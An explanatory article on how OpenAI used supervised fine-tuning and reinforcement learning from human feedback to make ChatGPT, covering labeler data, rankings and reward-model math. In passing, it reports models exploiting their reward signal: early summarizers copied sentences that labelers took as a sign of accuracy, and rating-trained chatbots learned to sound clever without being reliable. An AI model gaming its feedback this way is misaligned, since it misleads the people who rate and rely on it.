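# How RLHF turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT: training on human rankings and what it changed

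## The starting point: a model that continues text

ChatGPT is a conversational AI system that OpenAI released in November 2022. It is built on a language model from the GPT-3.5 family, which at first can only continue a piece of text. OpenAI trained the model to answer requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. This data included answers written by people and people's rankings of the model's own answers. OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, on human comparisons of outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

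It is hard to establish how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, although it often gets the credit, because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model, training on human-written answers and a free chat interface. Any estimate of RLHF's contribution has to start from what the model did before fine-tuning.

### Predicting the next token

A base model is a language model whose developers have trained it only to predict the next token of text. Tokens are the units that a model reads and writes. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them, most of them whole words and the rest parts of words. The model gives a document a probability by multiplying together its predictions for each token, given all the tokens before it:

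$$p(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} p(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is the token at position $k$. During training, an algorithm runs the model over real documents and slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, software draws a token from the same predictions, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats.

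OpenAI made its first instruction-following models from GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training examples came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a more selective set of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Nothing in the training marks a question as something to be answered. Many questions in such text are followed by answers, but many others appear in exams, worksheets and lists, where they are followed by another question.

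*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect by comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of it. The prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing prompts in French instead of a story: one about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their stories, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, and one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which the frog, lost and exhausted, jumps into a time machine and lands in the past on a starry night.

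GPT-3's output continues the prompt rather well, though it is useless as an answer. All three lines are in the right language, open with the same verb as the prompt and stay near its theme. A page that begins with a writing prompt may well go on to list more of them, and the model had no other information about what sort of page it was continuing.

Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave reporters the same diagnosis, using the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), he said GPT-3 failed because it guessed at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, the model might well respond with more requests like it, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old and another to explain the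 big bang.

These examples don't establish how often it happened, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to make a point, though they did not choose among the outputs. In another example, they showed the models a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and stopped there. Yet on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time, and InstructGPT's answer was not quite correct. So the base model could often do the task, but it didn't reliably do it when plainly asked. Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting the text of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions, and the model had been trained only to predict.

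### Getting work out of GPT-3

In 2020 and 2021, people got useful work out of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, a paid service that took in text and returned the model's continuation. They learned to write the opening of a document in which what they wanted would naturally come next. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, uses the word "coaxed" for this. Users shared successful wordings on blogs and social media.

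The sample prompts in the appendix to the InstructGPT paper, which are fictional but modelled on real use, show how differently people wrote for the two models. An InstructGPT user who wants a simple summary types an instruction to summarize the text for a second-grade student. A GPT-3 user instead writes a short story that begins "My second grader asked me what this passage means" and then gives the passage. The last line says that the parent rephrased it in plain terms, and it ends with a colon, after which a summary for a child is about the only thing that fits.

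Few-shot prompting was a more systematic version of the trick. Take an instruction such as "Say whether this tweet is positive or negative: My train was cancelled again." Rewritten as a few-shot prompt, with invented tweets, it looks like this:

```
This is a tweet sentiment classifier.

Tweet: The new library is lovely.
Sentiment: positive

Tweet: Two hours on hold and then they hung up.
Sentiment: negative

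Tweet: My train was cancelled again.
Sentiment:
```

The text now has an obvious pattern, and the most likely next token is one of the two labels. A base model may well continue past the label and generate a fourth tweet, so the user also has to tell the software where to stop.

Brown and colleagues had measured how much this helped. They call a prompt zero-shot if it contains only a description of the task, one-shot if it adds a single worked example, and few-shot if it adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. These are some of its accuracy scores, in percent:

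| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

On WebQuestions the score nearly triples, and since the model was unchanged, it must already have been able to produce the extra correct answers. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, looked unlike its training text. In LAMBADA, the right answer is always a single word that ends the sentence, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations that are valid English. Presenting the test as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with several already filled in, removes the ambiguity. The model did worse with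 one filled-in example than with none, perhaps because it needed several to recognize the pattern.

Users had to find the examples, give up part of a short context window to them and guess at the wording. Even specialists had to search for a good prompt. When Ouyang's team wanted a fair baseline to compare with InstructGPT, two of its members, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest in which each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for the best text to put before an instruction. Fine-tuning offered a way to do that work once, by changing the model itself, so that a plain request would be enough.

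### Learning from comparisons, 2017 to 2020

The method OpenAI chose was first used on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This requires a formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and choose the one in which the system behaved better. They fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the system while people kept comparing clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to make.

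People can recognize a good backflip without being able to demonstrate it on a one-legged robot or define it in code, which makes it a good fit for the method. Good prose is somewhat similar. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The model continued short excerpts from books, and labelers (the paid workers who supply the human judgments) picked the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 choices that favored vivid physical description, people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The team's summarization models did less well. They mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

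In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the writer's. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the human summaries. Some of that advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their score against the human-written summaries by about five percentage points. Even so, training on human comparisons improved summaries on this task more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

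InstructGPT applied the same recipe to nearly anything a customer might type. Labelers first write demonstrations, or examples of good answers, and developers train the base model to reproduce them token by token. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers then rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt from best to worst, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model that gives any prompt and response a single score. Finally, the SFT model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the SFT model. Developers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement stages with outputs from the improved model.

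### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

The public record of ChatGPT's training is a few paragraphs long. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. It used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Its labelers, whom the post calls AI trainers, wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, converted into dialogue form. For the rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, selected one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO, and went through several iterations of the process.

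OpenAI has not published the quantities an outsider would need to reconstruct the work, including how many conversations the trainers wrote, how many rankings they made, how large the reward model was, how strong the penalty was, and how many iterations "several" means in its post. This is common for commercial models, whose makers, as Barolo notes, decide what to reveal about their training data.

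The InstructGPT paper, by contrast, gives dataset sizes, formulas, settings and test results, so it is the natural stand-in for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it used the same methods for both models, and ChatGPT's training data included the InstructGPT data. The match is still loose, because InstructGPT started from GPT-3, not GPT-3.5, and its labelers classed only 8.4% of the customer prompts in its ranking data as chat, whereas ChatGPT's new data was all conversation. OpenAI may also have collected far more data for ChatGPT than for InstructGPT. The paper's figures can therefore show how each step works and what scale was enough to make it work on GPT-3, but they do not measure ChatGPT.

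## Collecting the human data: prompts, demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI needed examples of requests to teach GPT-3 to answer them, but its customers seldom wrote any because they were used to prompting the model indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had labelers write both the prompts and the answers for the very first InstructGPT models. The figures for this work are from InstructGPT, not ChatGPT.

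### Where the prompts came from

Labelers wrote some prompts for arbitrary tasks, with variety as the only requirement, and others as few-shot prompts. They also wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for API access. To keep those applications private, one labeler read them and wrote vague task descriptions, without identifying details, for the others to work from.

OpenAI trained a model on answers to these prompts and, according to its InstructGPT announcement, put it on the API in January 2021. This model accepted plain instructions, so customers sent them. Most of the later prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out models by hand. The team left out prompts from customers' finished products because consent was easier to get on the Playground. Whenever users there switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw a message that OpenAI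 might train future models on their prompts.

Logs of this kind are repetitive, since a customer testing a product may send the same template a hundred times with one name changed. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept no more than about 200 from any one user. The average customer in the reward model's training set contributed 5.35 prompts, so the cap can only have affected a few heavy users. The team also split the data by user, so no customer with prompts in the training set had any in the validation or test sets. Otherwise the test set would have included near-copies of training prompts, and a good score might have meant only that the model had learned a customer's template. Annotators removed personal information before training.

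Labelers sorted the prompts in the reward model's dataset by use. The examples here paraphrase the paper's fictional samples:

| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
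| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a customer's complaints from a chat log |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of the prompts, and these have no single correct answer. A program can check whether a model labeled a tweet correctly, but not whether it wrote a good story about a bear and a seal, so OpenAI needed people to judge the outputs.

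The prompts were not very representative of what the public might ask. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward their networks. A language-detection program classified about 96% of the data as English, and the team thought the true figure might be 99% or higher.

### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Customers' prompts could be about almost anything, so the team wanted people who would notice when text might hurt or offend someone.

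OpenAI screened candidates with a test. The researchers marked any prompts and outputs in a set that might provoke strong negative feelings, then measured how often each candidate marked the same ones. Candidates also ranked several outputs by overall quality, for comparison with the researchers' rankings, and wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. They were also asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and this question helped it build a team that could cover a range of groups. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own marking and ranking, and a grade of 6 out of 7 on writing. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

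OpenAI hired labelers partly because they ranked outputs the way its researchers did. The labelers worked from the researchers' written instructions and asked them about hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the team small to make this contact possible. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the data reflects their own preferences as well as the labelers'.

Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous demographic survey. Of them, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are rough because about half of the team did not answer, and each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

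The labelers' pay is unknown. The conference that accepted the paper asks researchers whether they report the hourly wage of such workers, and Ouyang and colleagues answered no. In the survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair. The closest figure is from TechSpot, which reported that Alexej Savreux, a contractor in Kansas City, earned "$15 per hour and up" for work on OpenAI's models. The paper's acknowledgments thank a labeler of the same name.

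### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI divided the prompts into a training set for each stage:

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT total overstates how varied the demonstrations were. Early on, labelers often wrote one instruction with several question-and-answer pairs, and the team turned each pair into a separate training example. An instruction with five pairs became five examples, each training the model to produce one answer with the other four pairs as context. The demonstrations were also short. Their median length was 18 tokens, about a dozen words, on labelers' prompts and 39 tokens on customers' prompts.

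Supervised fine-tuning uses these examples much as the original training used web pages. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration with tokens $y_1 \cdots y_T$, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})$$

The loss falls as the model gives each token of the labeler's answer a higher probability. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on text in which an answer follows every request, so it becomes more likely to follow a request with an answer. Fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

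The team trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or full passes through the data. The validation loss, measured on examples held back from training, stopped improving after one epoch. This is the standard sign of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Yet with more epochs, the model's outputs scored higher on the reward model, and people liked them better.

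Ouyang and colleagues report this but don't really explain it. A plausible reason is that validation loss depends on the probability of one labeler's exact words. Suppose a labeler's answer begins with "Bartholdi", but the model has become almost certain that it should begin with "The". The loss on that token is very high, even if the model would have gone on to write a good answer. Extra epochs may have made the model overconfident about wording, which users wouldn't see, while making it noticeably more consistent about answering as the labelers did.

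The team chose its final SFT models by their reward-model scores because validation loss was a poor guide to what people liked. The SFT model is the natural example of what demonstrations can do alone, but the researchers had already used rankings to pick it, so comparing it with InstructGPT may slightly understate the rankings' effect. For reinforcement learning, the team started from separate versions trained for only two epochs, on a mix that included 10% text of the kind GPT-3 was originally trained on, because this helped the later stage.

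When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it pointed out that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what the labeler knows. Collecting more demonstrations would not fix this mismatch. If a labeler writes down the year of an obscure battle and the model never learned it, training pushes the model to produce a year anyway. If the labeler doesn't know the year and says so, a model that did know it learns to withhold it. Rankings avoid part of this problem because the labeler judges text that the model produced.

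### Ranking the outputs

Labelers were shown a prompt with four to nine outputs to rank. Most of the outputs came from the SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. If the task was too unclear, the labeler could skip it.

The labeler first rated each output separately for overall quality, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Other questions covered sexual or violent content, harmful advice, insults to a protected group and moral judgments. The labeler then saw all the outputs together on one screen and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties for outputs of similar quality.

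Take the question about the Statue of Liberty from the paper's samples, with four invented outputs:

| Output | Text | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sculptor Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it, and Gustave Eiffel engineered the iron frame. | 1 |
| B | Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi. | 2 |
| C | The Statue of Liberty stands in New York Harbor and is popular with visitors. | 3 |
| D | Thomas Edison built it in 1920. | 4 |

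This ranking contains six pairwise judgments: A beats B, A beats C, A beats D, B beats C, B beats D and C beats D. In general, $K$ outputs yield $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine outputs yield 36. If the labeler had tied C and D because neither contains useful information, the team would have dropped that pair and trained on the other five.

By that arithmetic, the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties. Speed is the only reason Ouyang and colleagues give for having labelers rank so many outputs at once. A labeler would have to read 72 texts instead of nine to produce 36 pairs from separate two-way comparisons. But the pairs are less informative than their number suggests, because all six in the example come from one person's reading of one question. If that person misjudged D, three of the six may be wrong.

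The labelers also gave scores from 1 to 7, so the team could have trained the reward model to predict those scores. The general argument for using rankings instead is that scores depend on the scorer. One labeler may give a 5 where another gives a 6, and the same labeler may be harsher in the afternoon than in the morning. Both labelers may still agree that A is better than B. Comparing attempts is also easier than producing one, as with the robot's backflip. Someone who can't write good rap lyrics about a news article can usually say which of four attempts is best.

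The ranking doesn't show how much better one output is than another. A is slightly better than B, and B is far better than D, but both pairs are recorded only as "better", and the loss OpenAI used to train the reward model doesn't include the size of the gap. The ranking also doesn't measure absolute quality, since one output would still have come first if all four had been false. Nor does it record the labelers' reasons. Their yes-or-no answers marked D as untrue and C as ignoring the question, but the reward model was trained only on the order, which placed both below A and B.

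### What the labelers put first

OpenAI asked labelers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these criteria can conflict. If a user asks for five health benefits of an herb that has none, one output might do as asked and invent five, while a more truthful one would say there is no good evidence for any.

OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing InstructGPT's training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, because Ouyang and colleagues write that this was what they really cared about.

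The mismatch arose because putting harmlessness first in training would have required the team to decide when the model should refuse a request. The right answer depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too. The team left this problem for future work. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to refuse some inappropriate requests, but it has not published the instructions that ChatGPT's trainers followed.

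The published excerpts from the InstructGPT instructions are for the final evaluations. Under these instructions, a helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly, and does not ramble. A truthful output corrects false premises. If the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, it should say that she didn't, not that the reasons are unclear. Labelers could rank a much more helpful output above one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

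### How often they agreed

Even with screening, instructions and a chat room, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Random choices would agree 50% of the time on pairs without ties. Ouyang and colleagues call the rate quite high for such a complex task. It is close to the 73% agreement among OpenAI's own researchers in the earlier work on summaries, where the task was much narrower.

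The team also hired some labelers who took no screening test and produced no training data. These labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening did not clearly make people more consistent, though that had not been its main purpose.

A simple model gives a feel for what 72.6% means. Suppose that on every pair there is a majority view, and that each labeler follows it with probability $q$. Two labelers agree if both follow it or both depart from it, so

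$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726$$

which gives $q \approx 0.84$. About one judgment in six would go against the majority. Real disagreements probably cluster on close calls such as C and D above, so easy pairs would be more reliable than this and hard ones less. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. Nobody was there to outvote an eccentric judgment, and the data does not show where a second labeler would have disagreed.

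### From prompts to conversations

The customers' prompts for InstructGPT were mostly single requests, but a chatbot has to handle messages that make sense only in context. In a sample conversation from OpenAI's launch post, a user complains that some code isn't working, and ChatGPT asks whether this is all of it. The user's reply, that it is "just part of it", is not an instruction on its own.

This is presumably why OpenAI had its trainers write whole conversations for ChatGPT, playing both the user and the assistant. The requests were again invented, as labelers had invented the earliest InstructGPT prompts, and they reflected what trainers thought users would say. The model-written suggestions also make it less clear what counts as a demonstration, because a trainer who accepts a suggestion with a few edits is approving the model's answer more than writing one. OpenAI has not said how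 often that happened.

For the rankings, trainers talked to the chatbot itself, so the conversations included its own earlier replies, including its mistakes. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's replies at random, generated several alternatives to it from the same conversation up to that point, and had a trainer rank them. Random selection gave the reward model examples from the beginning, middle and end of conversations. But the trainer still judged one reply at a time, so a clarifying question that would have led to a much better answer two messages later got credit only if the trainer foresaw that.

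It is unclear how many people did this work. *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (Albergotti and Matsakis, early 2023) reported that the company had taken on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, about 60% of them for data labeling. That figure covers many kinds of labeling, including image labeling, so it is weak evidence of how many people ranked ChatGPT's replies.

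### The workers in Kenya

The best-known report on the labor behind ChatGPT is about labeling toxic text, not writing demonstrations or ranking responses. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described work that OpenAI outsourced to the company Sama from November 2021. About three dozen people in Kenya read passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, much of the text apparently from the internet, and labeled them by type. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before it reached users. OpenAI said the work also helped it remove toxic material from training data.

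The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama disputed the wage figures and said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax. Three employees told Perrigo that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, eight months early.

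These workers classified text for a filter, which can block an output without changing how the language model behaves. They did not compare a chatbot's answers, and their labels did not become the reward in RLHF. The Kenyan wages are therefore not evidence of what OpenAI's rankers earned, though the labeling work does show that the finished product depended on more kinds of human labor than the three-step recipe includes.

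### Who supplies the feedback now

Rating chatbot answers for pay has since become an industry. Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, launched the platform Outlier in 2023. Nieman Lab found journalists on it who were paid by the hour to write test prompts and grade outputs for accuracy and grammar. Another supplier, Surge AI, specializes in RLHF data and experts' preferences, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

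The people giving feedback are increasingly specialists. About 30,000 lawyers, doctors, cooks and others work by the hour for Mercor, founded in 2023, often on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

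Much of the work of producing human data is no longer ranking. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, a former journalist whom the article calls Katya joins a Mercor project where several hundred people write prompts, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes that answer ideal. A single task takes hours. According to the article, the work changed because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable enough. Programming was the exception, since code can be tested by running it. Written criteria are an attempt to create a similar test for work such as financial analysis or advertising copy. Katya's next assignment was closer to the work of 2022, as she rated real conversations with a chatbot on how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

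OpenAI also buys this newer kind of data. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, quoting Business Insider, describes a project in which some 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers earn at least $50 an hour creating material about occupations from farming to commercial flying. Digital Today adds that each freelancer invents a worker with a job like their own, writes a request as if to a colleague, and specifies the reference material and what the finished work should include. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that demand among Chinese developers has also shifted, from simple labels to whole tasks, simulated software in which a model can attempt them, and rules for scoring the result.

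Models now supply some of the feedback. Anthropic published an early version of the method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. The company gave a language model two responses to a prompt and a written principle, such as a preference for the less harmful response, and had the model choose the response that better fit the principle. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. A model can compare responses far faster and more cheaply than a labeler, but it is likely to repeat its mistakes, and collecting more of its comparisons will not average them out.

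## Turning rankings into a reward score

A ranking covers only the four to nine outputs that a labeler read. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes many responses that nobody has ranked, and the reward model gives each one the numerical score that the training algorithm needs. OpenAI has not published details of ChatGPT's reward model, so the settings and accuracy figures here are InstructGPT's.

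### From comparisons to scores

The method rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analyzing paired comparisons. It gives each response a positive strength $s$ and assumes that a labeler picks A over B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

If A is three times as strong as B, labelers choose A three times in four. A neural network's output can be negative, so it is convenient to write the strength as $s = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

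$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give A a 73% chance of winning, and so do 11.2 and 10.2. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, it requires A to beat C with odds of exactly 6 to 1, but real labelers' choices need not follow that pattern.

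The rankings record which response won but not by how much, so the gap between two scores reflects how consistently labelers choose. The best-fitting scores are close together when labelers split on similar pairs, and far apart when they nearly always choose the same way. A large gap therefore means that labelers would reliably prefer one response, even if it is only slightly better. Two copies of an essay that differ only by a glaring typo in the first line could get very different scores, because nobody would pick the copy with the typo.

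### The loss, and what it does to the scores

To fit the scores, OpenAI minimized a loss that Ouyang and colleagues define. For a single prompt, it comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The sum runs over the pairs in the labeler's ranking, where $w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $l$ is the other. The reward model scores them $r_w$ and $r_l$, which depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, $\theta$. $K$ is the number of responses the labeler ranked, so the fraction in front divides by the number of pairs. Without it, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a prompt with four (six pairs). Training then averages the loss over all the prompts.

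Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeler's choice. With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss on the pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the labeler chose the first response and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the labeler chose the second.

Training reduces the loss by following its slope. With $p$ for the probability that the model gave to the actual result, the slopes are

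$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial r_w} = -(1 - p), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial r_l} = 1 - p$$

so each update pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount, and pushes harder the less likely the model had made the result. Suppose one could adjust the scores directly, in steps of 0.1 times the slope. If the favorite won, the scores would move from 1.2 and 0.2 to 1.227 and 0.173. After an upset, they would move to 1.127 and 0.273, nearly three times as far and toward each other.

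The same happens with a full ranking. In the Statue of Liberty example, the labeler ranked A above B, B above C and C above D. If all four scores start at zero, the higher-ranked response in each of the six pairs has a one-half probability of winning. A wins three pairs, so its average push over all six is +0.25. B wins two and loses one, for +0.08, while C gets −0.08 and D gets −0.25. A single step puts the four scores in the labeler's order.

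In practice, the algorithm changes scores by adjusting the parameters that produce all of them, so raising A's score also raises the scores of similar responses, including responses to other prompts. This is how a model trained on about 33,000 prompts can score text that wasn't in its training data.

### How OpenAI trained the reward model

The reward model is a language model with a different final layer. GPT-3's final layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token, and OpenAI replaced it with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 already fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose this model mostly for historical reasons. Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results.

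A reward model produces a number at every token, but only the last one counts as the score, because the model has not processed the whole response until then. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows this in an open reproduction of OpenAI's earlier summarization work. For one short summary, the reward model's output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker, so the summary's score was 0.65. The numbers before the end were almost always negative, regardless of the summary.

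InstructGPT came in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. The instability was also a problem because OpenAI used a copy of the reward model as the starting point for the network that predicts future reward in PPO. The larger model would also have made reinforcement learning require far more compute. In preliminary tests, the smaller one led to equally strong language models.

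At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. With nine ranked responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model was training on the same text eight times. The team then grouped all the pairs from one prompt into a single training example. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and the algorithm computes all 36 comparisons from those scores. This took much less computation and gave much better accuracy on held-out data.

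Each batch held 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons, so a full pass through the 33,207 training prompts took only about 519 updates. OpenAI stopped after one pass because further epochs quickly made the validation loss worse. This may reflect its setup more than a general rule. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models and found that a second epoch sometimes helped. Eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two epochs.

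The loss requires one response in each pair to be preferred over the other, so OpenAI dropped tied pairs. As a result, no example directly taught the reward model to give equally good responses equal scores. Malik and colleagues test for this with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and both well above any wrong answer.

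The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. As a last adjustment, OpenAI set the zero point by shifting all scores by the same amount, so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then means, on average, that a response is better than a typical demonstration. But the shift is the same for every prompt and the training data never compares responses to different prompts, so a poem that scores 2 is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1.

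### How often it matched the labelers

To test whether the reward model had learned the habits of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. The models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time (±0.4 points) for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) for those in the group left out. An appendix to the paper swaps the two figures, presumably by mistake. The small drop suggests that the model mostly learned preferences the labelers shared, although all of them had passed the same screening.

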